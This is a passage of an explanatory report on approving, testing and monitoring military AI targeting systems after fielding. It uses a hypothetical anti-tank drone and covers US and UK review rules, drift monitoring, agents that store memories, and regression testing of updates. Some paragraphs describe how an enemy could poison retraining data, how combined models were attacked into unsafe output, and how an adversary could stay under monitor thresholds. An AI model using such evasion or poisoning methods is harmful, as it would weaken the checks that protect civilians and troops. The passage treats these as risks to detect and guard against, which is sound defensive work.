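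| First stage | One battalion, 200 approved attacks, then a pause for review |
| Stop early if | An attack hits civilians or friendly forces, or nine attacks hit wrong targets |
| Expiry | 31 October, the first lasting snow or any software change, whichever comes first |
| Accepted by | The army's acquisition executive, with the battalion's commander agreeing in writing |

Two hundred attacks would include about five wrong ones at the rate seen in the test, and about eight at the 3.9% limit. The official is accepting those wrong attacks, and the record should give their number as well as the percentage.

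The threshold of nine wrong attacks is a compromise, since a lower one would catch a problem sooner but cause more needless stops. If the drone does as well as it did in the test, it will have about a 1 in 20 chance of reaching nine wrong attacks in the first stage and making the unit stop needlessly. If hurried crews let the rate of wrong attacks rise to 6.7%, the unit will have about a 9 in 10 chance of stopping. The threshold works only if people find out what the drone hit, so the official should refuse the staged option if nobody will do that work.

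The record should also include any written objection from the testers. If the official overrules them, later reviewers can see what warning the official received and why the official rejected it.

### The American senior reviews

Directive 3000.09 also requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

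The drone that needs an operator's approval is exempt from these reviews if the military does not intend it to attack on its own in any mode. Officials are supposed to document that judgement before development and again before fielding. The drone that attacks while an operator watches needs both reviews. The directive exempts some supervised weapons, but only for jobs such as defending bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, and only against equipment. Hunting tanks is not one of those jobs. The drone that flies out of radio range also needs both reviews.

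An approval covers a particular use. If the army later wants to use the drone in towns, and towns differ enough from open country to fall outside the original approval, the drone has to go through both reviews again. It also has to repeat them if its algorithms, its targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially.

Before fielding, reviewers look for evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy, that operators understand its limits, and that its controls allow appropriate human judgement. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so two panels could reach different decisions on the same test report.

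The reviews don't cover early research, prototypes or field experiments, as the official responsible for the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive any review except the legal one in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaign group that wants a ban on such weapons, calls the waiver a significant loophole.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that four years later the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since asked for more information. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes a provision, titled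 "Notification of waivers", that adds legal reviews to existing rules on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, although the United States has not joined the protocol.

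Reviewers ask whether a specific treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users can't direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. For the drone, the last question depends heavily on test results, because a lawyer can't tell from the recogniser's specification whether it separates tanks from tractors. The law also sets no error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate.

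The drone might be lawful to use over an empty valley but not in a busy town. The lawyer's approval should therefore state the conditions it depends on, and these should match the conditions in the decision record. Even after the drone passes an Article 36 review, commanders still have to judge each attack, including whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

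Article 36 doesn't create a body to inspect states' reviews, and states don't have to publish them. It is also unsettled how far the duty to review covers software that only recommends targets. A cautious state would review such software when its output strongly affects whom the military attacks, because a wrong recommendation can lead to the same strike as an autonomous weapon's error.

Under the counter-drone memorandum, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to the official announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be enough for a familiar gun with a good test report. For a trained recogniser, much depends on whether the lawyer or the programme office decides that the information is complete.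 The lawyer can delay the start of the ten days until missing snow data arrive, but if the programme office decides, the lawyer may have to approve a weapon without them.

### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into requirements for planning, building, testing, using and retiring a system. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee the work in the main parts of the ministry, and riskier systems need approval at a higher level.

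JSP 936 covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons, while the American directive covers only weapon systems. A British headquarters that bought a program like Maven would therefore have to assess its risks under the same policy that applies to an armed drone. In the United States, the main guidance specific to such a program is a 2021 memorandum on responsible AI. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a GAO director told KJZZ that it is a memo and not a department instruction.

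The British approach covers more systems, but it relies on officials to rate the risks honestly. A team that rates its targeting software as a simple search tool will face a less demanding approval process. JSP 936, the ministry's AI policy, doesn't replace the Article 36 legal review, since a system can comply with the policy and still be unlawful in some uses.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

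In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He argued in a memorandum that the office did redundant work beyond what the law required, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office now has about half as many people to do the work that Directive 3000.09 assigns to it.

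The Department of War's AI strategy, which followed in January 2026, created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including those for testing. The board can't waive test rules that Congress has written into law, such as the rule that the largest weapon programmes must complete operational testing before full production. Many purchases of cheap drones are too small for that law to cover, so the board could waive most of the requirements for testing those drones.

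The strategy also sets a goal of putting the newest frontier models (the most capable general AI models) into use within 30 days of their public release. This goal applies to products such as the language model used with Maven, not to the drone's recogniser. Thirty days is short for a serious test. A team running ten independent missions a day would need all 30 days to complete 299 missions, leaving no time to plan the test, train crews or fix anything. Testers also have the least guidance for these models, because the Pentagon's operational test manual doesn't yet cover generative models.

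Suppliers also have less say in how their models are used. The Pentagon now requires them to accept "any lawful use", as Arms Control Today reports, and it took action against Anthropic when the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A fielding official can no longer count on the supplier to rule out an untested use, and so has to rule it out in the decision record.

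In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to make frontier models widely available "without delay" and to test AI rigorously. It also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If officials enforce this, troops should keep using the version that was tested until the government approves a change.

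Under the counter-drone memorandum, officials must now count delay as an operational risk, and anyone who rejects a request must send written reasons to a joint task force. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. The published summary includes no similar duty to explain an approval. An official who is unsure will therefore find it easier to say yes, which seems to be the intention. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so programmes should work from that version.

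Directive 3000.09 has not visibly changed. A senior official told the Senate in May 2026 that it needed updating, and NSPM-11 then set the deadline that passed in September. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the January strategy "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. That is doubtful, since the president ordered the directive updated five months later and Pentagon officials still cite it. But the directive is department policy, not a statute, so a new version could drop the requirement.

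### Speed against independent testing

One argument for fielding military AI quickly is that adversaries are making progress with it. The targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 argues that this progress and the pace of future war may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems, Bloomberg reports. Soldiers can also die while a useful defence awaits approval. And people learn things from using a system that they can't learn on a test range, as Maven's staff did when they encountered snow and wrecked tanks in Ukraine. The leaders of Project Agincourt write that their systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk.

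Suppose enemy drones kill three soldiers a month at a base, and a new automatic gun would prevent one of those deaths. If the base waits three months for a test, three soldiers will die whom the gun would have saved. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the gun has a fault that the test would find. If nobody found the fault, the gun would shoot down a transport aircraft with 60 people aboard. On average, the test would save six lives. If the chance of a fault were 5%, the test would save three, the same number lost by waiting. Nobody knows that chance before the test, while reports of dead soldiers arrive every month, so officials under pressure will tend to give the fault too little weight. In this case, the base might avoid most of the conflict by using the gun at once, on the condition of switching it off whenever friendly aircraft are near.

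This calculation omits a risk Gallego raises, that a host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces after a friendly-fire incident. That risk gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident.

Independent testers matter because the people who build or buy a weapon want it to succeed. A Senate bill would create a command for robotic systems with its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review. The command would probably test faster and know its equipment better, but it would also be judging weapons it had already paid for.

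The Pentagon's mine-resistant trucks can be cited both for and against fielding equipment before testing is finished. From 2007 the Pentagon rushed them to Iraq while testers were still working on them, and many officers credit the trucks with saving lives. But *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2013) found that they saved few more lives than cheaper vehicles with medium armour.

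The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because torpedoes were expensive. The torpedo ran too deep, and its exploders often failed. Submarine crews reported these faults early in the war, but the bureau responsible for the torpedo blamed the crews, and the last major fault persisted until late 1943. Live tests could have exposed the faults in peacetime, and the bureau could have learned of them within weeks from the crews' reports if it had believed them.

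A 2011 Pentagon study of delayed programmes found that testing itself seldom caused the delay. More often, tests revealed that the weapon didn't work, and fixing it took time. The test office helped produce the study and had an interest in that finding, but the distinction matters because cancelling such a test leaves the fault in the weapon for soldiers to find later.

None of this shows which course produces better AI systems. Urgent programmes often get more money and use simpler technology, so their results would differ from those of slow programmes even with identical testing. No public study seems to compare AI targeting systems fielded quickly with similar ones that went through full independent tests. The Pentagon could start collecting evidence by recording, for every waiver, the test skipped, the faults that appeared in use and whether the test would have found them.

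## Monitoring the system after fielding

The drone's approval expires on 31 October even if nobody has changed the software, because changes in a system or its surroundings after fielding can make earlier test results a worse guide to how it will perform. Changes that have this effect are called drift.

The enemy causes some drift on purpose. Tank crews notice which disguises fool the recogniser, so they copy those and drop the others. The seasons bring harvesters in July and snow in December, and a unit that moves to another front sees different lorries and farm buildings. Dust scratches the camera lens and hard landings knock it out of alignment, so a recogniser trained on sharp pictures has to work with blurred ones. After months of mostly correct proposals, the drone's crew may also check less carefully, so the catch rate can fall even if the drone has not changed.

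Some of these changes are hard to see in a fleet's average. Snow affects every drone overnight, but a lens wears out on one drone at a time. If the share of attacks that are wrong rises from 2% to 20% for one drone in 20, the fleet's average rises only from 2% to 2.9%.

### Agents that keep a memory

The drone's recogniser treats each picture separately, but many AI agents store notes from one task and use them in the next. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined how this and other features of agents affect test evidence in command and control, the work of directing forces. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and sorted them into four groups.

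| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe and sort its possible behaviour in advance | It combines its tools in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They can specify its inputs | It chooses which sensors and databases to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems stays fixed | New tools and further agents join after approval |
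| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same behaviour | Each step builds on the last, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Stored memories alter its behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | Its objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | One agent's free-text output becomes another's input |
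| Supervisability | An operator can step in to prevent harm | The operator lacks an accurate picture of it, or time to act |

For the first assumption, Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between rear areas. Another removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both fall into the category "reassign a unit", so a tester who tries one example from each category may never see the dangerous one. On composability, they cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

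The assumption that matters most for monitoring is that a system's behaviour changes only when somebody declares a software change, which is when armies normally repeat tests. Suppose an agent that ranks targets reads on Monday that a white van near a crossroads carried soldiers, and stores the note "white vans here are military". On Thursday, because of that note, it moves a baker's white van up the list. The model, program and version number are still the ones the testers approved, so nobody declares a change or repeats the tests.

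Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem at sea. An agent maintains a picture of the surrounding ships from one watch to the next, and the officer coming on duty inherits both its observations and its guesses, with no way to tell them apart. Wiping the agent's memory at each handover would restore the system the testers examined, but the navy would lose the continuity it wanted the agent for.

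Engineers can test the effect of memory by giving the agent the same task with and without its stored notes. They can also keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was at approval, run it on a sample of the live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. If only the agent in service ranks the baker's van as military, the cause is probably in its memory. The agent in service may still be right when the two differ, because its notes may contain accurate information that the frozen copy lacks. If the enemy has found a disguise that works against the underlying model, both copies will be wrong and the comparison won't reveal the error.

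Deleting the bad note may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied it into a summary, passed it to another agent and used it in a plan. Engineers can trace those copies only if the software recorded each note's source when storing it. Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems seldom do this.

They conclude that some of the evidence for an agent can only come from its use in service, which makes the decision to field it "a continuing act". The official who approves an agent has to set a date or an event after which the evidence no longer counts, and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The drone's decision record does this for a much simpler system. An expiry date matters even more for an agent with memory, because the event that should trigger a new test may not appear in the version history.

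The study proposes ways to gather evidence for the first three groups of assumptions but not for supervisability. Testing supervisability requires experiments with people, which the testing practices in the review didn't cover. The study therefore doesn't determine how much situational awareness and time an operator needs to supervise an agent, or how much workload is too much.

The study also doesn't establish how quickly test evidence goes out of date. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and did no operational testing. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in command and control. For Richard and colleagues, a main unresolved question is how large a change should trigger a new test.

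### What to record and compare

Monitoring starts with a log of every proposal. The drone's software should store the picture, the scores, the label, the software version and the camera's serial number. It should also store the crew's decision, how long the crew took and the reason for any override. For an agent, the log should also include the sources it consulted and the memories it used. If a drone destroys itself in an attack, any part of the log it hasn't transmitted is lost.

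The raw scores are worth storing as well as the percentages, because the combine harvester and the tank both appeared as "tank, 98%" and only their raw scores differed. If the typical highest raw score falls over a week, the drone may be encountering things that were missing from its training pictures.

A buyer has to secure access to these records in the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), a review of federal purchases, found that some agencies buy AI as a service, with the vendor continually supplying outputs. The vendor may then hold the only complete log. The review lists monitoring performance and obtaining data rights among the long-standing difficulties of federal purchasing. A programme without rights to the data will struggle to monitor the system's performance.

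A log lets analysts compare the pictures from service with the test pictures. A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between each condition's share of the service pictures and its share of the test pictures.

| Condition | Share of test pictures | Share this week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Rain | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Snow | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

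Half of 80 is 40, so 40% of this week's pictures would have to have been taken in different weather to match the test. Analysts can make the same comparison for brightness, sharpness or the range of raw scores. They don't need to know what was really in the pictures, so they can have a result the same day.

The people monitoring the system should compare each week's pictures with those in the original test, not just with the previous week's. If the alarm sounds only when the share of pictures showing snow rises by ten percentage points in a week, a rise of eight points a week will never set it off, and after six weeks the share will be 48 points higher than at the start. Richard and colleagues make the same objection to monitors that keep updating their own baseline, because a slow decline can become part of the baseline. They add that an enemy who learns where the thresholds are can stay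 just below them.

A change in the pictures is a warning that the recogniser may be making more errors, but it doesn't prove it. The recogniser may still be accurate in snow, for example. Errors can also increase when the pictures look the same as before, such as when an army starts moving soldiers in ordinary white vans.

The crew's overrides also provide information, but they are easy to misread. The table starts from the drone's operational test, in which the crew reviewed 500 proposals.

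| | Wrong proposals | Caught | Correct proposals overruled | Overrides, share of all proposals | Wrong attacks, share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 50 | 40 | 30 | 14% | 2.3% |
| Crew less careful | 50 | 20 | 30 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Recogniser worse | 115 | 92 | 26 | 24% | 6.0% |
| Both somewhat worse | 75 | 41 | 28 | 14% | 7.9% |

The share of wrong attacks roughly triples in each of the last three rows. Overrides fall if the crew gets worse and rise if the recogniser does. If both get somewhat worse, the two effects cancel out and the override rate stays the same as in the test, even though the drone is at its most dangerous. The override rate can also fall because the recogniser has improved and the crew has less to reject.

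To tell these cases apart, the unit can repeat the planted-error trials with its own crews every few months, using errors they haven't seen. Even a small trial can reveal a large decline. Suppose a crew reviews 20 planted errors and the unit flags a decline if the crew catches 12 or fewer. The unit will flag a crew that still catches 80% of errors about 3% of the time, and a crew whose catch rate has fallen to 40% about 98% of the time. Crews may concentrate harder when they know about the trial, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

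### Finding out what a strike hit

None of this measures how often the drone attacks the wrong thing. That requires finding out what it hit, and in war such information is scarce. The target is usually on ground the enemy holds. The drone's video may end at impact, and smoke hides what is left. By the time a satellite passes over, the enemy may have towed the wreck away or put a decoy in its place. A burnt tractor and a burnt armoured car can also look much alike from above.

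Checking also takes aircraft and analysts that a commander would rather use to find the next target than to look again at one already marked "destroyed".

The strikes that people manage to check tend to be in open ground, by day and close to friendly troops, where the recogniser also works best, so they are not typical of all strikes. A wrong attack in a town may be discovered because residents film it, while the same mistake on a remote farm goes unreported. Proposals that the crew rejected get even less attention, so the unit seldom learns which were real tanks.

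Suppose a unit makes 200 attacks a week, 150 in open country and 50 in woodland, and 2% are wrong in each. The enemy then starts to use better decoys in the woodland, and the error rate there rises to 18%. The unit now makes about 12 wrong attacks a week, three in the open and nine in the woodland, so its overall error rate is 6%. If checkers can determine whether an attack was wrong in only 20 cases a week, and 19 of those are in the open, they will find an average error rate of only 2.8%. They would need about two years to distinguish that from 2% with reasonable confidence.

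The unit can reduce this bias by choosing the cases before anyone knows how easy they will be to check. The software could pick one in ten approved attacks at random and reserve a reconnaissance flight for each. Somebody who didn't approve the attack should judge the result, using a source that didn't contribute to the proposal. The unit should check a random sample of rejected proposals in the same way.

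Some of the chosen cases will stay unsettled, and the unit should report these as unknown. If checkers settle 12 of 20 cases and find one wrong attack, the error rate in the sample lies between 5%, if all eight unknown attacks were right, and 45%, if all eight were wrong. Leaving out the unknown cases would give 8%, and counting them as successes would give 5%.

### How long a threefold rise goes unnoticed

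Even perfect checks on a random sample take time to reveal a change. Suppose the share of wrong attacks rises from 2% to 6%, while the unit still makes 200 attacks a week and verifies 10% of them, or 20. At the old rate it would find a wrong attack about once every two and a half weeks, and at the new rate slightly more than one a week. A single week's result is weak evidence of a change, because the unit would find at least one wrong attack in 33% of weeks at the old rate and in 71% at the new one.

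The unit wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it has happened. The usual approximation, which treats the number of errors as following a bell curve, gives the number of verified cases *n* from the old rate *p*₀ and the new rate *p*₁:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much results vary by luck, and are 0.140 for the old rate and 0.237 for the new one. The numerator is 0.230 + 0.200, or 0.430. Dividing it by the difference of 0.04 gives 10.75, and squaring that gives about 116.

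At 20 verified cases a week, collecting 116 cases takes 5.8 weeks. In that time the unit makes 1,160 attacks, of which about 70 hit the wrong target. At the old error rate about 23 would have, so some 46 extra attacks hit the wrong target before the unit has collected enough cases. Even then, there is a 20% chance that the unit will miss the change and have to keep collecting cases.

Checking a larger share of attacks shortens the delay.

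| Share of attacks verified | Weeks to 116 cases | Extra wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6 | 93 |
| 10% | 5.8 | 46 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 19 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 9 |

At a slower pace of attacks, a rise in the error rate takes more weeks to detect, but the number of extra wrong attacks by then is the same. A unit that makes 50 attacks a week would need 23 weeks, and 46 extra attacks would still go wrong. A smaller rise can do more damage because it takes longer to detect. If the rate goes from 2% to 4%, detecting it takes 391 verified cases. At about 200 attacks a week, that means nearly 20 weeks and 78 extra wrong attacks.

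These figures are somewhat optimistic. The bell curve fits only roughly when errors are this rare, and an exact calculation gives 131 cases, with an alarm at the sixth error. Checkers also make mistakes, and if they recognise only 70% of wrong attacks, the approximation gives 168 cases instead of 116, and 67 extra wrong attacks. The calculation also assumes that counting starts on the day of the change. A unit that averages over the last few months will mix the new errors with older, better results and notice the change later.

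However, the unit can act as soon as the sixth error appears instead of waiting for the whole batch. At a 6% error rate, that takes 100 verified cases on average, or five weeks. The unit can also act on faster signals, such as snow in the pictures, which analysts can detect on the first day. An order to stop using the drone in snow would avoid most of the delay, but the unit would miss some real tanks.

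For the drone, the official could therefore set several thresholds in advance.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Pictures show a condition outside the operating envelope | Stop use in that condition the same day |
| One camera's pictures are less sharp than any in the test | Ground that drone |
| A crew catches 12 or fewer of 20 planted errors | Stop that crew's approvals until it has retrained and passed a new trial |
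| Six wrong attacks among 131 or fewer random checks | Suspend the whole fleet |
| Any attack on civilians or friendly forces | Suspend the whole fleet until investigators find the cause |

With 20 checks a week, the unit would complete about eight batches of 131 a year, each with nearly a 5% chance of a false alarm. So a fleet with nothing wrong would have about a one in three chance of a needless suspension each year. A commander who needs the drone will be tempted to dismiss a real alarm as false, so the power to suspend the drone is safer with somebody who doesn't depend on it for the day's operations.

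### The ten Pentagon projects

This work needs people, money and a right to the data, all of which somebody has to arrange before fielding. In an October 2026 report requested by a Senate committee, GAO examined whether the Pentagon follows its 2021 memorandum on responsible AI. The memorandum's six tenets encourage real-time monitoring, among other things. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

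GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, each about one AI project, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included systems that identify targets automatically. Three of the ten officials said they "don't know" whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ. Six said their teams had identified risks with using the project in an operational environment, and four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

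A project with a "don't know" answer may still have a monitoring plan, and the GAO director in charge of the review told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO also selected the ten projects, so the answers don't show that 30% of all 378 uses lack a monitoring plan. Still, programmes decide early on what the software will log and what data the contract covers. A team that leaves monitoring until after fielding may find that the drone never stored the pictures the team needs.

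It is also unclear who would notice the gap. According to GAO, a central office issues guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. That office's Responsible AI Division, whose job was to build trust through testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten posts. Military Times reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. A council for sharing problems between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

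GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's duties and how often it meets, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had not carried out either by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Neither would require a project to check what its system hits. An official who wants these checks for the drone has to make them a condition of fielding, and name the person who will do them and the aircraft that person can use.

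## Updating the system in the field

By August, the drone's crews have reported dozens of harvesters that the software labels "tank", and random checks confirm the fault. The unit can avoid farmland, or the company can retrain the recogniser. Retraining will probably correct the harvester labels, but it will also change the labels on many pictures that nobody complained about, including some that were right. Under the decision record, any software change ends the drone's approval, so an official has to approve the new version.

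### Collecting and labelling new pictures

The company needs pictures of harvesters from the drone's own camera, and these can be hard to get. May Casterline, who co-chaired the National Academies study of Air Force testing, told Federal News Network that commercial companies tend to send all their data to a central cloud, while military systems often work where uploading is difficult. Most of the pictures may therefore come from the few units with good connections, so the team should check them against the condition grid.

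Crews' decisions are the easiest labels to collect, but they are unreliable. In the drone's operational test, the crew approved 430 proposals, ten of them wrong, and rejected 70, of which 30 were real tanks. If the company labels everything the crew approved "tank" and everything it rejected "not a tank", about 2% of the "tank" labels will be wrong, but so will 43% of the "not a tank" labels. Trained on these labels, the new version will ignore odd-looking tanks and give higher "tank" scores to the harvesters that fooled the crew. Crews will then approve more of those harvesters, adding more wrong labels. To prevent this, the company should record where every label came from and train only on labels that somebody has confirmed from another source. It also needs a sample of objects the recogniser ignored, because crews are never shown the tanks it misses.

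An enemy that knows the company retrains on pictures from the front can plant misleading ones. For a few weeks, it could fix an orange panel to every lorry that drones are likely to see. Once people had labelled those pictures, the recogniser might learn that an orange panel means "truck". The enemy would then move the panels to its tanks. Checking the labels wouldn't expose this kind of data poisoning, because they would all be correct. Engineers can instead look for details that appear almost only with one label, add them to stored pictures of tanks and see whether the recogniser's answer changes. They can also limit how many pictures come from any one place or week.

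### Retraining without losing old skills

To save time, a company might continue training the current model on the harvester pictures alone. That training would not reward the model for recognising a tank at the edge of a wood, so it could lose that skill while learning about harvesters. Specialists call this catastrophic forgetting. If the company has kept the old pictures, mixing them with the new ones reduces the problem.

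Adding "harvester" as a fourth class would give the recogniser the right answer it lacked, but it could also cause new errors on the old classes. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) added classes to a small model on two standard collections of images. With ordinary training, the new version failed on 9% of the old-class pictures in one collection and 14% in the other that the old version had got right. The total error rate on old classes rose from 26% to 28% in the first collection and from 33% to 40% in the second. This happens partly because more classes leave less room between them, so a slight shift can push a picture into the wrong one.

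An updated system can get cases wrong that the old one got right, even when the training data stay the same. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image models that differed only in their random starting numbers. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5% of the pictures and correct errors on about as many.

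Developers can reduce the number of new errors an update makes on cases the old model got right. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to stay close to the old one's output, especially on pictures the old one had got right. The share of pictures with such new errors fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate stayed near 30%. A military buyer could ask in the contract for such training and for a count of these new errors in every test report.

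### The regression test

Testers now run both versions on the same 1,000 pictures, which the company has not seen.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version has raised accuracy from 90% to 92%. It corrects the old version's errors on 6% of pictures but makes new errors on 4%, which account for half of its 80 errors. The two accuracy figures alone don't show this, so testers need to compare the versions picture by picture and then sort the changes by condition.

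| Condition | Pictures | Old version right | Fixed | Broken | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with harvesters | 300 | 240 | 50 | 5 | 285 |
| Fields without harvesters | 300 | 290 | 4 | 5 | 289 |
| Roads | 200 | 185 | 3 | 8 | 180 |
| Edge of a wood | 200 | 185 | 3 | 22 | 166 |

The company has fixed the harvester errors, but accuracy at the edge of a wood has dropped from 92.5% to 83%. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good there, each of the 25 changed answers would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, and 22 or more breakages would occur in about one in 13,000 tests. On the roads, eight or more breakages among 11 changes would occur by chance 11% of the time, so the testers need more road pictures before they blame the update. Both calculations assume that every picture shows a different scene.

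Testers should also check what kind of mistake each broken case involves. Labeling a tank a "truck" means a missed target, but labeling a bus a "tank" may lead to a strike on civilians. Testers should repeat the deception tests too, because a new version can be fooled by tricks that the old one resisted. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes this problem.

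A regression set becomes less reliable the more it is used. If the company learns after each update which pictures failed, it will start to tune the model to them, and the scores will rise faster than the model improves. Testers can slow this by reporting only totals for each condition and replacing some of the pictures each time.

### Why a better model can lower the catch rate

Crews learn where a recogniser fails. After a summer with the old version, they double-check anything large and boxy in a wheat field but trust a "tank" label at the edge of a wood.

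Suppose the crew checks all 1,000 labels and used to catch 80 of the old version's 100 errors, so 20 got through. The new version makes 80 errors. Half are errors the old version also made, and the crew still catches 80% of those, or 32. The other 40 are unfamiliar, and the crew catches only 40% of them, or 16. The catch rate falls to 48 out of 80, or 60%, and 32 errors get through. The recogniser makes fewer errors than before, but the number that get through has risen by 60%. The crew would have to catch 70% of the unfamiliar errors to bring that number back to 20. The crew may also keep overruling labels that the update has corrected.

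This finding goes back to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), in which online workers played a game with an AI called Marvin. Marvin judged whether objects were defective and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

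Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. Their scores improved if the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had failed on, such as small blue squares. If it failed on different objects, they did worse than workers who got no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

Marvin's players saw the result of every decision, while a drone crew often never finds out what it hit, so the crew may take much longer to relearn. But a real recogniser's failures are messier than Marvin's, which followed a simple rule. Crews may therefore know them less well to begin with, and an update would make less of their knowledge obsolete. How far a real crew's performance drops after an update therefore needs to be measured.

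Telling crews about an update helps only if they see the right examples. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people try out updates to a software agent in a simple grid game. Most of them saw the old and new versions side by side and chose one. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people chose the better version only 42% of the time if they watched both in the situation where they had corrected the agent, but 73% of the time if they watched a situation where the two versions' results differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the examples, so a commander can't judge a briefing by whether the crews liked it.

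A useful briefing for the drone's crews would show the 22 broken pictures from the edge of a wood as well as the repaired harvesters. Even that may not change what the crews do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes between feedback that changes people's stated beliefs about an AI too little or not at all, and feedback that changes those beliefs but not how people rely on the AI. Testers should therefore repeat the planted-error trial, mixing old and new errors in the same proportions as the new version makes them. A trial that reused last year's errors would probably give the old 80%.

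### Trial, release and rollback

Before any crew depends on the new version, a few drones can run it in the background while crews see only the old version's labels. Analysts then check only the pictures that the two versions label differently, which in the example would be at least 100 in 1,000. This comparison misses errors that both versions make in the same way.

Next, one battalion gets the new version, with a limit on the number of attacks before a review, like the limit in the drone's first decision record. If all goes well, the rest of the force follows. Some drones will miss the update because they are in storage or out of contact, and a crew that flies both versions has to remember two sets of weaknesses. The screen should therefore show the version number, and each crew should fly only one version. It is useful for different battalions to have different versions temporarily, because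 a fault in the new version then can't affect the whole force at once.

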